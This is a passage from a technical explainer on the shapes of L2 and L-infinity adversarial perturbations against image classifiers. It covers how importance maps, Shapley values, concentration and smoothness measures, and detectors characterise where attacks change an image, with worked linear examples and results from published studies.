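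For a linear classifier, a region's L2 magnitude in maps like those of Wang and colleagues is proportional to √Q. The L2 magnitude map therefore already ranks the regions by L2 importance, without masked attacks. The L-infinity perturbation is flat, so its magnitude map doesn't show how the regions rank, but masked attacks do.

### The same rule for Shapley values

Preventing the attack from changing one region at a time tests that region only when the attack can change all the others. The Shapley value instead averages a region's contribution over all possible groups of other regions that the attack can change. The contribution is how much smaller the perturbation needed for a successful attack becomes when the attack can change that region too. If the attack can't change any region, it can't succeed and the perturbation size is treated as infinite, so Wang and colleagues add a border around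 the image that the attack can always change.

The ranking rule carries over to Shapley values. The proof uses a formula from *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) for the difference between two players. Applied to attack costs with N regions, it reads:

value of i − value of j = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, over all groups S without i and j, of [cost(S with j) − cost(S with i)] / (number of such groups of the same size)

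In the linear L2 case, the minimum perturbation size for a group is m divided by the square root of its summed squared weights, including the border's. If region i has a larger Q than region j, adding i to any group gives a smaller minimum than adding j. Every bracket in the sum is therefore positive, so i has the higher Shapley value. The same argument works for L-infinity with A in place of Q.

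The order is the same as before, but the maps look quite different. The following shares are for the four values from the first example, each treated as a region, plus a border with a single value of weight 1:

| Value | One at a time, L2 | One at a time, L-infinity | Shapley, L2 | Shapley, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 4 | 85% | 60% | 49% | 37% |
| Weight 2 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 27% |
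| Weight 1 | 2% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Weight 1 | 2% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

Shapley values are more even because they include small groups of pixels. For example, an attacker who can change only the border benefits greatly from any additional pixel, even a weak one.

This makes the Shapley shares depend strongly on the border's weight. If that weight is 0.1 instead of 1, all four shares lie between 23% and 28% under both norms. As the border gets weaker, the perturbation needed to attack through the border alone grows without limit, and every region gets equal credit for reducing it. Two Shapley maps can then look almost identical because both are almost flat. High similarity between an L2 and an L-infinity importance map is convincing only if the maps also vary clearly from region to region.

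### Pixel limits

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) solves the linear problem exactly with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. Under L2, each value changes in proportion to its weight unless it reaches 0 or 1 first and stops there. Under L-infinity, each value changes by the same amount unless it reaches one of those limits. The algorithm sorts the values by how soon they reach a limit and calculates how much the remaining values must change.

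The limits can upset even the rule that single values keep their order. In the example with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, suppose the value with weight 4 can move by only 0.4 in the helpful direction. It then contributes 1.6, and the other three have to supply the remaining 6.4. The costs rise to 2.64 under L2 and 1.6 under L-infinity, and putting each value off limits raises them further:

| Value off limits | Rise in L2 cost | Rise in L-infinity cost |
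|---|---|---|
| Weight 4, limited to 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Weight 2 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| Weight 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Weight 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The value with weight 2 is now the most important under both norms. The limited value still ranks above those with weight 1 under L2, but it ranks last under L-infinity.

For minimal perturbations of a whole photograph, the limited pixel range probably matters little in most places, because most changes are tiny. It matters more when most of the image cannot be changed and the rest has to change a lot. The pixel values that can change may be unable to close the margin, in which case the linear problem has no solution. When this happens in one of its steps, the FAB attack of Croce and Hein pushes every useful value to its limit, which brings the image as close to the approximate boundary as the pixel range allows.

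### Curvature

In a network, the gradient takes the place of the linear classifier's weights and varies with the image, so the linear formula no longer gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. For smooth classifiers, Hein and Andriushchenko proved a lower bound on that size by dividing the margin by the largest gradient norm within a chosen distance of the image. This is the L2 norm for L2 perturbations and the sum of the gradient's absolute entries for L-infinity perturbations. The bound is exact for a linear classifier. For a curved one, the smallest perturbation that works may be larger than the bound, and a perturbation computed from the gradient at the original image may not change the answer.

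Many networks are piecewise linear, and within one linear piece an attacker can still find the minimal perturbation efficiently. Repeating this for every piece would give the exact minimum for the whole network, but *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) says this is infeasible in practice because there are far too many pieces.

Curvature also means the two norms may no longer share one set of weights. Mehouachi and Jabari show that, if the loss curves upward around the image, the best L2 perturbation of a given size is proportional to the gradient at the perturbed image rather than at the original. The best L-infinity perturbation likewise takes its signs from the gradient at its own end point. The two attacks and their masked versions all end at different images, where the gradients may differ. The cosine formula assumes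 a single set of weights, so it can then be wrong, and so can the ranking by Q and A.

A small change to the last example shows how this could affect importance. Suppose the value with weight 4 can move anywhere in the pixel range, but its effect on the score levels off after a change of 0.4. The results are the same as in the table above, including the disagreement between the norms, even though no pixel is near black or white. The proof for Shapley values fails in a similar way. One region may be more useful than another in some groups and less useful in others, so the bracketed terms in the sum can have different signs.

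The gradient is more reliable for some classifiers than for others, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) offers a way to check. It computes the cosine between a perturbation from a single gradient step and one from ten steps. A low cosine means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the stronger attack ends up. A high cosine is less conclusive for importance maps, because it concerns only attacks on the whole image. Attacks that cannot change most of the pixels need a larger perturbation, and the linear approximation may fail for them even where it works well for attacks on the whole image.

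## Describing the shape of real perturbations

Perturbations computed for real networks look much as the linear model predicts. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) attacked ImageNet photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps, like BIM, but works under either norm. Their L2 perturbation follows the outline of the object and spreads into a halo around it, as do the L2 perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues published. Their L-infinity perturbation looks like random noise of almost uniform strength inside and outside the object.

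Shamir and colleagues attribute the difference to how each attack scales its steps. The gradient is strongest within the object and along its edges, and weak in the background. An L2 step keeps that contrast, while an L-infinity step removes it. They add that the L-infinity step therefore no longer points in the best direction but, as in the linear case, this is true only if the limit is on the perturbation's L2 norm.

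A few example pictures of perturbations are weak evidence and easy to misread. Researchers usually have to amplify a perturbation to make it visible. If they stretch each one to the full brightness range, a faint perturbation looks as strong as a large one, and a single extreme value makes everything else look flat.

The most recognisable part of a perturbation may contribute little to its effect on the classifier. Shamir and colleagues approximated the set of natural-looking images around each input and split each L2 perturbation into a part that stays within this set and a part that leaves it. In one CIFAR-10 example, the natural-looking part turned the grass under a plane blue, like the sea under a ship. On average, though, the natural-looking part accounted for only 8% of the change in the score gap for handwritten digits, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet.

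Those percentages are close to what the linear model predicts. If a perturbation is proportional to the gradient, each part contributes to the change in score in proportion to its squared norm. Based on the average norms, the natural-looking parts should have contributed about 7%, 3% and 3%. This supports using an L2 magnitude map as a rough guide to where the change in score comes from, although the experiment divided perturbations by how natural they looked, not by region.

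### Measuring concentration

Several numbers describe how unevenly a perturbation spreads its change. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use two. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, starts by sorting the absolute changes from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N:

Gini = 1 − 2 × [c₁(N − ½) + c₂(N − 1½) + … + c_N × ½] / [N × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)]

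It is 0 when all changes have the same size and 1 − 1/N when only one value changes. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute changes with the L2 norm:

Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖₁ / ‖c‖₂) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure runs from 0 for equal changes to 1 for a single change. Effective support is (‖c‖₁ / ‖c‖₂)², the participation ratio from the linear case applied to a perturbation instead of a gradient. Given N, each measure can be computed from the other.

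The L2 perturbation in the four-value example had changes in the ratio 4:2:1:1. In ascending order, they are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the bracket in the numerator is 3.5 + 2.5 + 3 + 2 = 11 and the denominator is 4 × 8 = 32. The Gini index is 1 − 22/32, or 0.31. The table adds the flat L-infinity perturbation and three other patterns.

| Sizes of the four changes | Gini | Hoyer | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
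| 1, 1, 1, 1 (L-infinity) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 (L2) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows show that the measures can give different answers about which pattern is more concentrated. The pattern with two unchanged values has the higher Gini index, but the pattern with one large spike has the higher Hoyer measure. It therefore makes sense to report both, along with the largest change.

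For a CIFAR-10 image, the linear model with Gaussian weights gives an L2 perturbation with a Gini index of 0.41, a Hoyer measure of 0.21 and an effective support of about 1,960 of the 3,072 values. Laplace weights give 0.50, 0.30 and about 1,540. These figures are useful benchmarks because a much more concentrated perturbation must come from a gradient with more extreme values, curvature or a poor search.

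### Location and smoothness

None of the three measures depends on pixel position. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels doesn't change any of the three values, so a perturbation that follows a dog's outline scores the same as one that scatters the same changes across the whole photograph.

Regional magnitude, the measure Wang and colleagues used, does depend on position, and under L2 it can be nearly even across an image whose single changes vary widely. Suppose the Gaussian weights of the CIFAR-10 image are scattered at random. Each of the 64 regions then combines 48 single changes, and the regional magnitudes typically differ from their average by only about 10%. The Gini index falls from 0.41 for single values to 0.06 for regions, and the L2 magnitude map would look almost as flat as the L-infinity one. A visibly uneven L2 map therefore shows that large gradients cluster in certain places,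 which the L2 norm alone does not guarantee.

Smoothness describes whether neighbouring pixels change alike. Duhme and colleagues found no established measure for adversarial perturbations and built their own, on the idea that smoothing alters a smooth pattern less than a rough one:

smoothness = −∫ e^(−α) × |smoothed perturbation − perturbation| dα

Here α is the strength of the smoothing, and the factor e^(−α) gives strong smoothing less weight. One version of the measure uses a Gaussian blur, and another removes fine detail with a frequency filter. A third measure predicts each pixel's change by extending the local slope from its neighbours, averages these predictions, and takes minus the L2 norm of the errors. In each case, a higher score means a smoother perturbation.

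A perturbation of uniform strength need not be smooth. The rows of changes +1, +1, +1, +1 and +1, −1, +1, −1 both have a Gini index of 0, because the magnitudes within each row are equal. Replacing each interior value with the average of itself and its two neighbours leaves the first row unchanged but moves each interior value in the second by 4/3. An L-infinity perturbation of uniform strength whose signs flip from pixel to pixel is therefore as rough as its norm allows.

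These smoothness scores also depend on the perturbation's size, unlike the measures of concentration. Halving a perturbation halves the difference that smoothing makes, so it scores as smoother even though its shape is the same. Dividing each perturbation by its L2 norm first would remove this effect.

### Measurements across norms

Duhme and colleagues varied p, the parameter of the Lp norm, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Using four image collections, they attacked five convolutional networks, which build their answer from small image patches, and four transformers, which relate all parts of the image to each other. For every classifier, collection and norm, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its original level, so that all attacks did comparable damage.

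As p rose, perturbations became smoother and generally less concentrated. Smoothness levelled off at around p = 1.4, while concentration fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was at about 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. Some of the rise in smoothness may reflect the perturbations' smaller size. At least in the linear case, an L2 attack needs the least L2 norm for a given effect, so it would score better on these measures even if its shape were no smoother.

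Their range stops at p = 2, so it provides no direct evidence about L-infinity. The linear formula for Lp norms implies that concentration keeps falling beyond p = 2 and reaches zero at infinity. But the same formula implies that concentration rises all the way down to p = 1, whereas both concentration measures peaked near p = 1.3.

Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm, since they used a version of APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from 1.01 upwards. That can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01 but not a peak at 1.3, because they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe both just below and above 1.3. Limits on pixel values may be part of the reason. At low p, an attack favors very large changes to a few pixels, and once those pixels reach black or white, it has to change others.

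The change of algorithm had a clear effect of its own. Although the norms at p = 1 and p = 1.01 are almost the same, APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe on most classifiers. Yet in the example images from ordinarily trained classifiers, APGD's changes clustered more on the main object. A count of changed pixels therefore doesn't measure how concentrated an attack is on one part of the image.

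In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues searched for minimal perturbations of 500 ImageNet photographs under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. They computed ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂, the square root of effective support, and its distribution shifted clearly upwards from L1 to L2 to L-infinity. They describe L2 perturbations as changing most pixel values but by very unequal amounts, and L-infinity perturbations as changing them by comparable amounts.

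The same ordering appeared with two different solvers, FAB and PWCF. PWCF is a general-purpose constrained optimiser that doesn't build perturbations from sign steps, so the flatness of L-infinity perturbations can't be only a by-product of the sign step in BIM or PGD. PWCF's solutions varied more in concentration from image to image than FAB's. Ties between L-infinity solutions could explain some of this variation.

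With fixed-budget attacks, Liang and colleagues found that the loss function also affected the perturbation's shape. PWCF left more changes close to zero when it maximised the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, than when it maximised the gap between scores. Their geometric explanation is that a budget well above the minimum allows infinitely many successful perturbations, some sparse and some dense, and the loss and the solver determine which one the attack reaches.

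### Traces for a detector

If L2 and L-infinity perturbations have different shapes, a detector might use different signs to tell each kind of adversarial image from a clean one. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, trained two detectors to separate adversarial from clean images, one given the image itself and the other given the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. The table gives the probability, on CIFAR-10, that each detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

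| Attack | Image detector | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2), untargeted | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Fast gradient sign method (L-infinity) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PGD (L-infinity), untargeted | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| PGD (L-infinity), targeted | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The gradient detector works on L2 attacks because these stop just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain and its loss is very sensitive to small changes in the input. Li and colleagues derive this from the formula for the loss. L-infinity examples usually lie further from the boundary, where the gradient is about as small as for a clean image, but their pixel changes are easy to detect.

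The contrast is real, but it comes mostly from how the attacks limit their perturbations rather than from the norm. The L2 attacks in the table look for minimal perturbations, while the L-infinity attacks use a fixed budget. A minimal L-infinity perturbation would also end at the boundary, so the gradient detector should catch it, and its smaller changes would be harder to find in the pixels. Attributing the traces to the norm would require training the same detectors on minimal perturbations of both kinds. The dataset also matters. On handwritten digits, the image detector scored at least 0.99 against every L2 attack, presumably because any change stands out against a plain black background.

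### Fitting inside the other norm's limit

Another way to compare shapes is to count how often a perturbation made under one norm also respects a limit on the other. The set of all perturbations within a limit is called a ball. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, made the count for ordinarily trained classifiers, with PGD under both norms:

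| Image collection | L-infinity limit | L2 limit | L2 perturbations inside the L-infinity ball | L-infinity perturbations inside the L2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were almost inevitable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.43, more than four times the limit. An attack that makes changes of that size would have to leave about 95% of the values unchanged to stay within the limit.

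The L2 perturbations are more informative. On CIFAR-10, an L2 perturbation that uses its whole budget fits inside the L-infinity ball only if its largest change is at most 7.8% of its L2 norm. If the 3,072 changes followed a Gaussian distribution, about 96% of perturbations would pass this test. Only 16% did, so real L2 perturbations have considerably larger peaks than Gaussian ones. The threshold is also 7.8% for the traffic signs, but almost none of those perturbations passed, so they were even more sharply peaked. For the two black-and-white collections, the threshold is 33% and all the perturbations passed, which reflects the generous limit more than the shape of the perturbations.

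Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) prove in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* that when the L2 and L-infinity balls have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share shrinks toward zero as the number of pixel values grows. For CIFAR-10 images, equal volume means perturbation limits of about 0.03 under L-infinity and 0.8 under L2, and the proof's bound on the shared fraction is below one trillionth.

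This result applies to points drawn at random from a ball, but an attack doesn't choose its perturbation at random. The 100% and 16% in the table show that volume is a poor predictor of where L2 perturbations lie.

Their measurements are more useful for describing shape. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training against the other norm:

| Attack and classifier | Average L2 norm | Average largest change |
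|---|---|---|
| L2 attack, ordinary training | 0.830 | 0.075 |
| L2 attack, L-infinity adversarial training | 0.830 | 0.200 |
| L-infinity attack, ordinary training | 1.400 | 0.031 |
| L-infinity attack, L2 adversarial training | 1.640 | 0.031 |

On the ordinary classifier, the largest change in an L2 perturbation is about five times the root-mean-square change, compared with less than four times for Gaussian changes. This agrees with the low overlap that Croce and Hein found on CIFAR-10. After L-infinity adversarial training, the ratio rises to about thirteen. The average L2 norm stayed the same, so the perturbation became more concentrated, not larger.

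The L2 norms in the L-infinity rows measure how close those perturbations are to flat. If every value changed by the full 0.031, the L2 norm would be 1.72. The actual norms are about 81% of that for the ordinary classifier and 95% for the adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall probably comes from pixels close to black or white and from values where successive sign steps cancelled out.

Araujo and colleagues also recorded where the adversarial examples found by the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack lay. On the ordinary classifier, most were inside both the L2 and L-infinity balls. After L-infinity adversarial training, most were outside the L-infinity ball but still inside the L2 ball. This shift is partly unavoidable, because where the training succeeds, any successful perturbation must have a peak too large for the L-infinity ball. Scaling up a perturbation raises its peak without changing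 its shape, so the PGD comparison at equal L2 norm is better evidence that the shape changed.

They conclude that L-infinity training leaves almost no robustness under L2, but their own results show more than that. Under the L2 version of PGD, accuracy was 37% with L-infinity training, 52% with L2 training and 0% with neither.

### Separating shape from size

A perturbation can have a lower peak because it is flatter or simply because it is smaller. The October 2026 study by Shirian and colleagues shows how to tell these explanations apart. Its L1 results are no evidence about L2 and L-infinity, but the design carries over. They wanted to know whether their cap on single changes really spreads a perturbation out or merely makes the attack use less of its budget. For each image they proceeded as follows:

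1. Run the capped attack and keep the perturbation if it succeeds.
2. Record the L1 norm that this perturbation actually has.
3. Run the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget.
4. Compare the two perturbations as a pair.

On CIFAR-10, this gave 4,367 pairs for APGD, and the two norms in a pair typically differed by less than one part in a million. With the cap, the median largest change fell from 0.306 to 0.063 and the median effective support rose from 37 to 90. On ImageNet, effective support rose from 215 to 1,770. Since the total change was the same within each pair, these differences come from how it was distributed.

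Two details of the study are worth copying. The comparison includes only images on which the capped attack succeeded, and Shirian and colleagues report how often the uncapped attack succeeded on the same images (99.3% on CIFAR-10), so readers can judge whether the comparison is fair. They also use several measures of shape, which was necessary because one of them, the share of the total change in the top 5% of values, was 100% on ImageNet both with and without the cap. Someone using only that measure might have concluded that the cap had no effect on shape.

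They also tested a shortcut, clipping the largest changes in a finished perturbation. Clipped APGD perturbations fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 47% of images, compared with 92% when APGD ran with the cap from the start. For FMN, the figures were 4% and 92%. Clipping removes part of the change without letting the attack compensate elsewhere. By the same logic, flattening a finished L2 perturbation is no substitute for running an L-infinity attack.

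L2 and L-infinity perturbations are harder to match because each attack limits a different norm. If the L2 attack's limit is set to the L2 norm of the L-infinity perturbation, the limit is larger than necessary, by about 25% in the linear case with Gaussian weights, and the attack may make changes it doesn't need. Matching the largest change to any value is worse. In the linear case, the L-infinity perturbation is the only one that succeeds without changing any value by more than the L-infinity minimum, so the two shapes would be identical by construction.

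A better comparison matches perturbations by effect, using minimal perturbations that reach the same class by the same margin. The Gini index, the Hoyer measure and effective support can then compare their shapes regardless of size. Smoothness measures can too, once each perturbation is divided by its L2 norm. The solver also affects the shape, so each norm needs at least two good algorithms. If two L2 attacks differ from each other as much as they differ from the L-infinity attacks, the norm does not explain the difference.

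## Computing which regions an attack depends on

A magnitude map takes very little computation once the perturbation exists, so it is a natural first guess at which regions an attack depends on. A quick way to check the guess is to delete the perturbation from one region at a time and measure how the classifier's scores change, which shows what each region contributed to that finished perturbation. A slower way, which an importance map requires, is to run the attack again with a region off limits to see how much the attacker needs it.

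### Deleting part of a finished perturbation

Suppose an attack has produced a perturbation δ that changes the answer to the target class. Deleting it from one region R means restoring the original pixel values there and leaving the rest of δ alone. The effect has two parts:

loss for the target = target's score with all of δ − target's score with δ deleted from R

recovery of the original class = its score with δ deleted from R − its score with all of δ

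Their sum is the removal effect, which is how much the region contributed to closing the margin. Computing a removal map on an 8-by-8 grid takes 65 passes through the classifier and doesn't require a new attack.

A map of the regions an attack depends on needs to account for both the drop in the original class's score and the rise in the target's, because a map based on only one would miss much of the attack. Wang and colleagues measured both effects by deleting groups of pixels from L2 perturbations. In ordinarily trained networks of three sizes, on photographs of birds and everyday objects, between 32% and 63% of the groups did more to lower the original class's score than to raise the target's.

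For a linear classifier, the removal effect is each pixel's weight times its change, summed over the region. It is proportional to the region's sum of squared weights, Q, under L2 and to its sum of absolute weights, A, under L-infinity. Since L2 magnitude is proportional to √Q, a region with three times the L2 magnitude of another has nine times the removal effect. The L2 magnitude map thus understates the differences between regions, while the flat L-infinity map doesn't show them.

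The example pictures from Wang and colleagues fit this. Their L2 magnitude maps usually resemble the importance maps for the same attack, and their L-infinity magnitude maps usually don't. In a portrait of a girl, the L-infinity perturbation covers the whole picture evenly, but the importance is mostly on the face.

An L2 perturbation can fail when its faint parts are removed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Structured Adversarial Attack* when they compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with StrAttack. StrAttack adds a penalty to the usual L2 objective, the sum of the L2 norms of small blocks of pixels, which pushes whole blocks of the perturbation to exactly zero. For the comparison, they kept only the largest changes in each Carlini–Wagner perturbation, as many as StrAttack makes, and deleted the others. Only 6.7% of the trimmed perturbations still worked.

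That number doesn't show that the faint changes are crucial, because a minimal perturbation only just reaches the decision boundary, so deleting any helpful change undoes it. On CIFAR-10 with random target classes, StrAttack changes 487 of the 3,072 values on average, or 16%. In the linear model with Gaussian weights, the largest 16% of the changes in an L2 perturbation close about 58% of the margin, but an attack trimmed to them would fail every time. The size of the score change is therefore a better measure than the number of attacks that still succeed.

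### Overlap with the regions a classifier uses

Xu and colleagues also compared perturbations with maps of the regions that matter to the classifier itself. They turn such a map into a mask B, which is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and compute

overlap score = ‖B × δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where the multiplication goes value by value. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does. With class activation maps, which highlight the regions that lead a network to recognise a given class, the average over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.77 for StrAttack.

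These scores are square roots of shares, so 0.65 means that about 42% of the squared change lies inside the mask, and 0.77 means about 59%. An evenly spread perturbation scores the square root of the share of the image that the mask covers, so it would also score 0.65 if the mask covered 42% of the image. StrAttack's higher score shows that it places a larger share of its squared change in the highlighted regions than Carlini–Wagner does, but the mask's area is needed to tell whether either attack favors those regions.

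The score is even less suitable for comparing norms, because a perfectly flat L-infinity perturbation always scores the square root of the mask's area, no matter how strongly the attack depends on the regions inside the mask.

Xu and colleagues also used the adversarial saliency map. For each pixel value, it multiplies the rate at which the target's score rises by the rate at which the original class's score falls, and it is zero unless both changes help the attacker. This rule excludes some very useful values. For example, if raising a value adds 5 per unit to the target's score and 0.1 per unit to the original class's, it narrows the margin by 4.9 per unit, but its entry in the map is zero. They varied the threshold from the 30th to the 90th percentile of the map, which lowers the score of a flat perturbation from about 0.84 to 0.32. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) still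 use the overlap score with saliency maps in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, where they treat a higher score as a sign of a more explainable attack.

The maps are more helpful for showing why the target class has to be held fixed. Xu and colleagues attacked photographs containing objects of both the original and the target class, such as a pug and a street sign. Both attacks weakened the region marking the original object and strengthened the one marking the target object. Different regions of the same photograph would matter if the target were different.

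### Running the attack again

StrAttack's results show that the effect of deleting changes from a perturbation can be a poor measure of their importance. Trimming a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to a small number of changes nearly always made the attack fail. Yet StrAttack, which makes equally few changes, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with random targets, and its average L2 norm was 0.353, only slightly above Carlini–Wagner's 0.347. As with clipping, nothing compensated for the deleted changes, whereas StrAttack could choose from the start where to make its changes and how large to make them.

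Xu and colleagues also describe an intermediate method, which takes a finished StrAttack perturbation, fixes its smallest changes at zero, and optimises the rest again. This is a masked attack whose mask comes from an earlier perturbation, whereas for an importance map the researcher chooses the mask.

In the linear case, deleting and re-running are closely related. If a region accounts for a share s of the total change in the score, putting it off limits multiplies the attack cost by 1/√(1 − s) under L2 and by 1/(1 − s) under L-infinity:

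| Region's share of the score change | L2 cost without it | L-infinity cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.16 times | 10 times |

For a linear classifier without pixel limits, a larger share always means a larger rise, so a removal map ranks the regions exactly as a set of masked attacks would, with a tiny fraction of the computation. If the rankings differ on a real network, the reason must be curvature, pixel limits or a poor search. Computing the removal map first still seems worthwhile, because it provides a check on the masked attacks.

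### The regional Shapley method

Wang and colleagues re-run the attack under many different masks and average the results as Shapley values. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid. For a 224-by-224 image, each region is a square of 28 by 28 pixels.
2. Add a border around the image.
3. Choose a set S of regions that the attack may change. Multiply the perturbation by a mask that is 1 in those regions and 0 in the others before adding it to the image.
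4. Run the attack with a fixed target class and record the norm of the perturbation as cost(S).
5. Allow changes in one more region i, run the attack again, and subtract the new cost from the old one.
6. Repeat with other sets and average the differences.

They use Carlini–Wagner for L2 and BIM for L-infinity. With N regions, the average is

importance of i = 1/N × the sum, over all sets S without i, of [cost(S) − cost(S with i)] / (number of such sets of the same size)

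Every set size has the same total weight, so the result includes cases where the attacker can change almost nothing and cases where the attacker can change every region except i.

The formula printed by Wang and colleagues subtracts the two costs in the opposite order from the one above, so a region that lowers the attack's cost gets a negative value. In their figures, however, such regions are dark red, and the caption assigns negative values only to blue regions, which it describes as raising the cost. The figures evidently follow the order above.

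A picture with two regions, a face and a wall, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the costs are 10 if the attack can change only the border, 8 with the border and the wall, 4 with the border and the face, and 3 with everything. There are two orders in which to open the regions:

| Order | Drop in cost from the face | Drop in cost from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Face, then wall | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
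| Wall, then face | 8 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 7, the difference between the cost with only the border and the cost with everything. Shapley values always add up to the total difference, so each one can be read as a region's share of it.

Excluding one region at a time would give 5 for the face and 1 for the wall, which is similar to the Shapley result. The two methods differ more when regions can replace each other. Suppose the regions are a left eye and a right eye, and the attack needs a perturbation of size 10 if it can change only the border, 4 if it can also change one eye, and 3.8 if it can also change both. Excluding one eye increases the required size by only 0.2, so a map made one region at a time would show both eyes as nearly unimportant, while their Shapley values are 3.1 each. Both results are correct,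 because an attacker can easily do without one eye but not without both.

### The border

Wang and colleagues add a frame around the picture so that an attack is still possible when every region is off limits. The frame makes the picture one sixth wider and one sixth taller, so on a 224-by-224 image it is about 19 pixels wide. It adds 36% to the area, as much as 23 of the 64 regions, which makes it a large player in the game. Its influence on the network also depends on details such as its colour. If the frame is black, an attack can only make its pixels brighter.

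The blue regions in the published maps, where the values are negative, are suspect. As in the masking test, opening a region to the attack can't increase the size of the smallest successful perturbation. If the border stays open throughout, each difference in step 5 is therefore zero or positive for true minimal perturbations, and so is any average of them, even if the researcher samples only a few sets. A negative value means that some of the attacks didn't find the smallest perturbation.

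Another possible explanation also attributes the blue to the computation. Wang and colleagues define the mask as 0 for all pixels outside the chosen regions. Read literally, this closes the border as soon as any region opens, so the first region replaces the border instead of joining it. If that region is weaker than the border, even a perfect attack then needs a larger perturbation. Keeping the border open in every run avoids this.

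### How many attacks it takes

Sixty-four regions form 2⁶⁴ possible sets, about 18 quintillion, which is too many for computing exact Shapley values, so Wang and colleagues sample. They don't state how many sets they used for the regional maps. A standard way to sample is to open the regions one by one in random order, which gives one difference per region. Each order takes 65 attacks, but two of them (border only and everything open) are the same for every order, so a hundred orders take 6,302 attacks for one image under one norm. That is 6.3 million gradient computations at 1,000 per attack, or 567 million at the 90,000 per attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted for Carlini–Wagner.

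Random orders also add noise that matters for comparing norms. Regions that open early get more credit because the attacker has few alternatives then. For a linear classifier with 64 equally useful regions and a border whose pixels are as influential as the rest, opening the first region reduces the minimum L2 norm of a successful perturbation seven times as much as opening the last, and the minimum L-infinity norm thirteen times as much. A region that comes early in many of the sampled orders will therefore look more important than the others, even though all are equally useful.

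If a researcher uses the same random orders for both norms, this error appears in both maps and makes them look more similar than they are. With separate orders, the errors differ and the maps look less similar. More samples reduce the error, but it is better to put every region in each position equally often. A researcher can do this with 4,034 attacks by taking one random order and starting it from each of its 64 places in turn, wrapping round at the end. In a related calculation for single pixels, Wang and colleagues sample the same number of sets of every size, which has a similar effect. Repeating the 4,034 attacks with a new order shows how much noise remains.

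### When pixels work together

Removal effects are easy to interpret only if the parts of a perturbation act independently. Wang and colleagues describe perturbed pixels that contribute nothing alone but together form a curve that the network responds to. Suppose two such pixels raise the score gap by 1 together and by 0 separately. Deleting either one removes the whole increase, so the two removal effects add up to 2, twice the actual increase. If instead either pixel alone would produce the full increase, each removal effect is 0, and the pair seems to have no effect.

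They measure this with an interaction score:

interaction of a group = Shapley value of the group treated as one player − sum of its members' separate Shapley values

In this game, the players are the pixels of one finished perturbation. The value of a set of pixels is the target class's score minus the original class's score when only those pixels keep their changes. A positive interaction means that the pixels strengthen each other's effect on this difference, and a negative one means that they weaken it.

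Groups with strong interactions did not follow visible objects or their parts. In the portrait of a girl, one group covered her neck, her hair and some other patches with no obvious meaning. Deleting one grid square will often cut through several groups and break patterns that extend into neighbouring squares, so part of the measured effect belongs to those neighbours.

Shapley values correct the double counting by averaging over many sets. In both two-pixel examples, each pixel's score-based Shapley value is ½. These values still describe only one finished perturbation. An attacker who can't change one pixel of a curve may be able to draw a different curve somewhere else, and finding out requires running a new attack.

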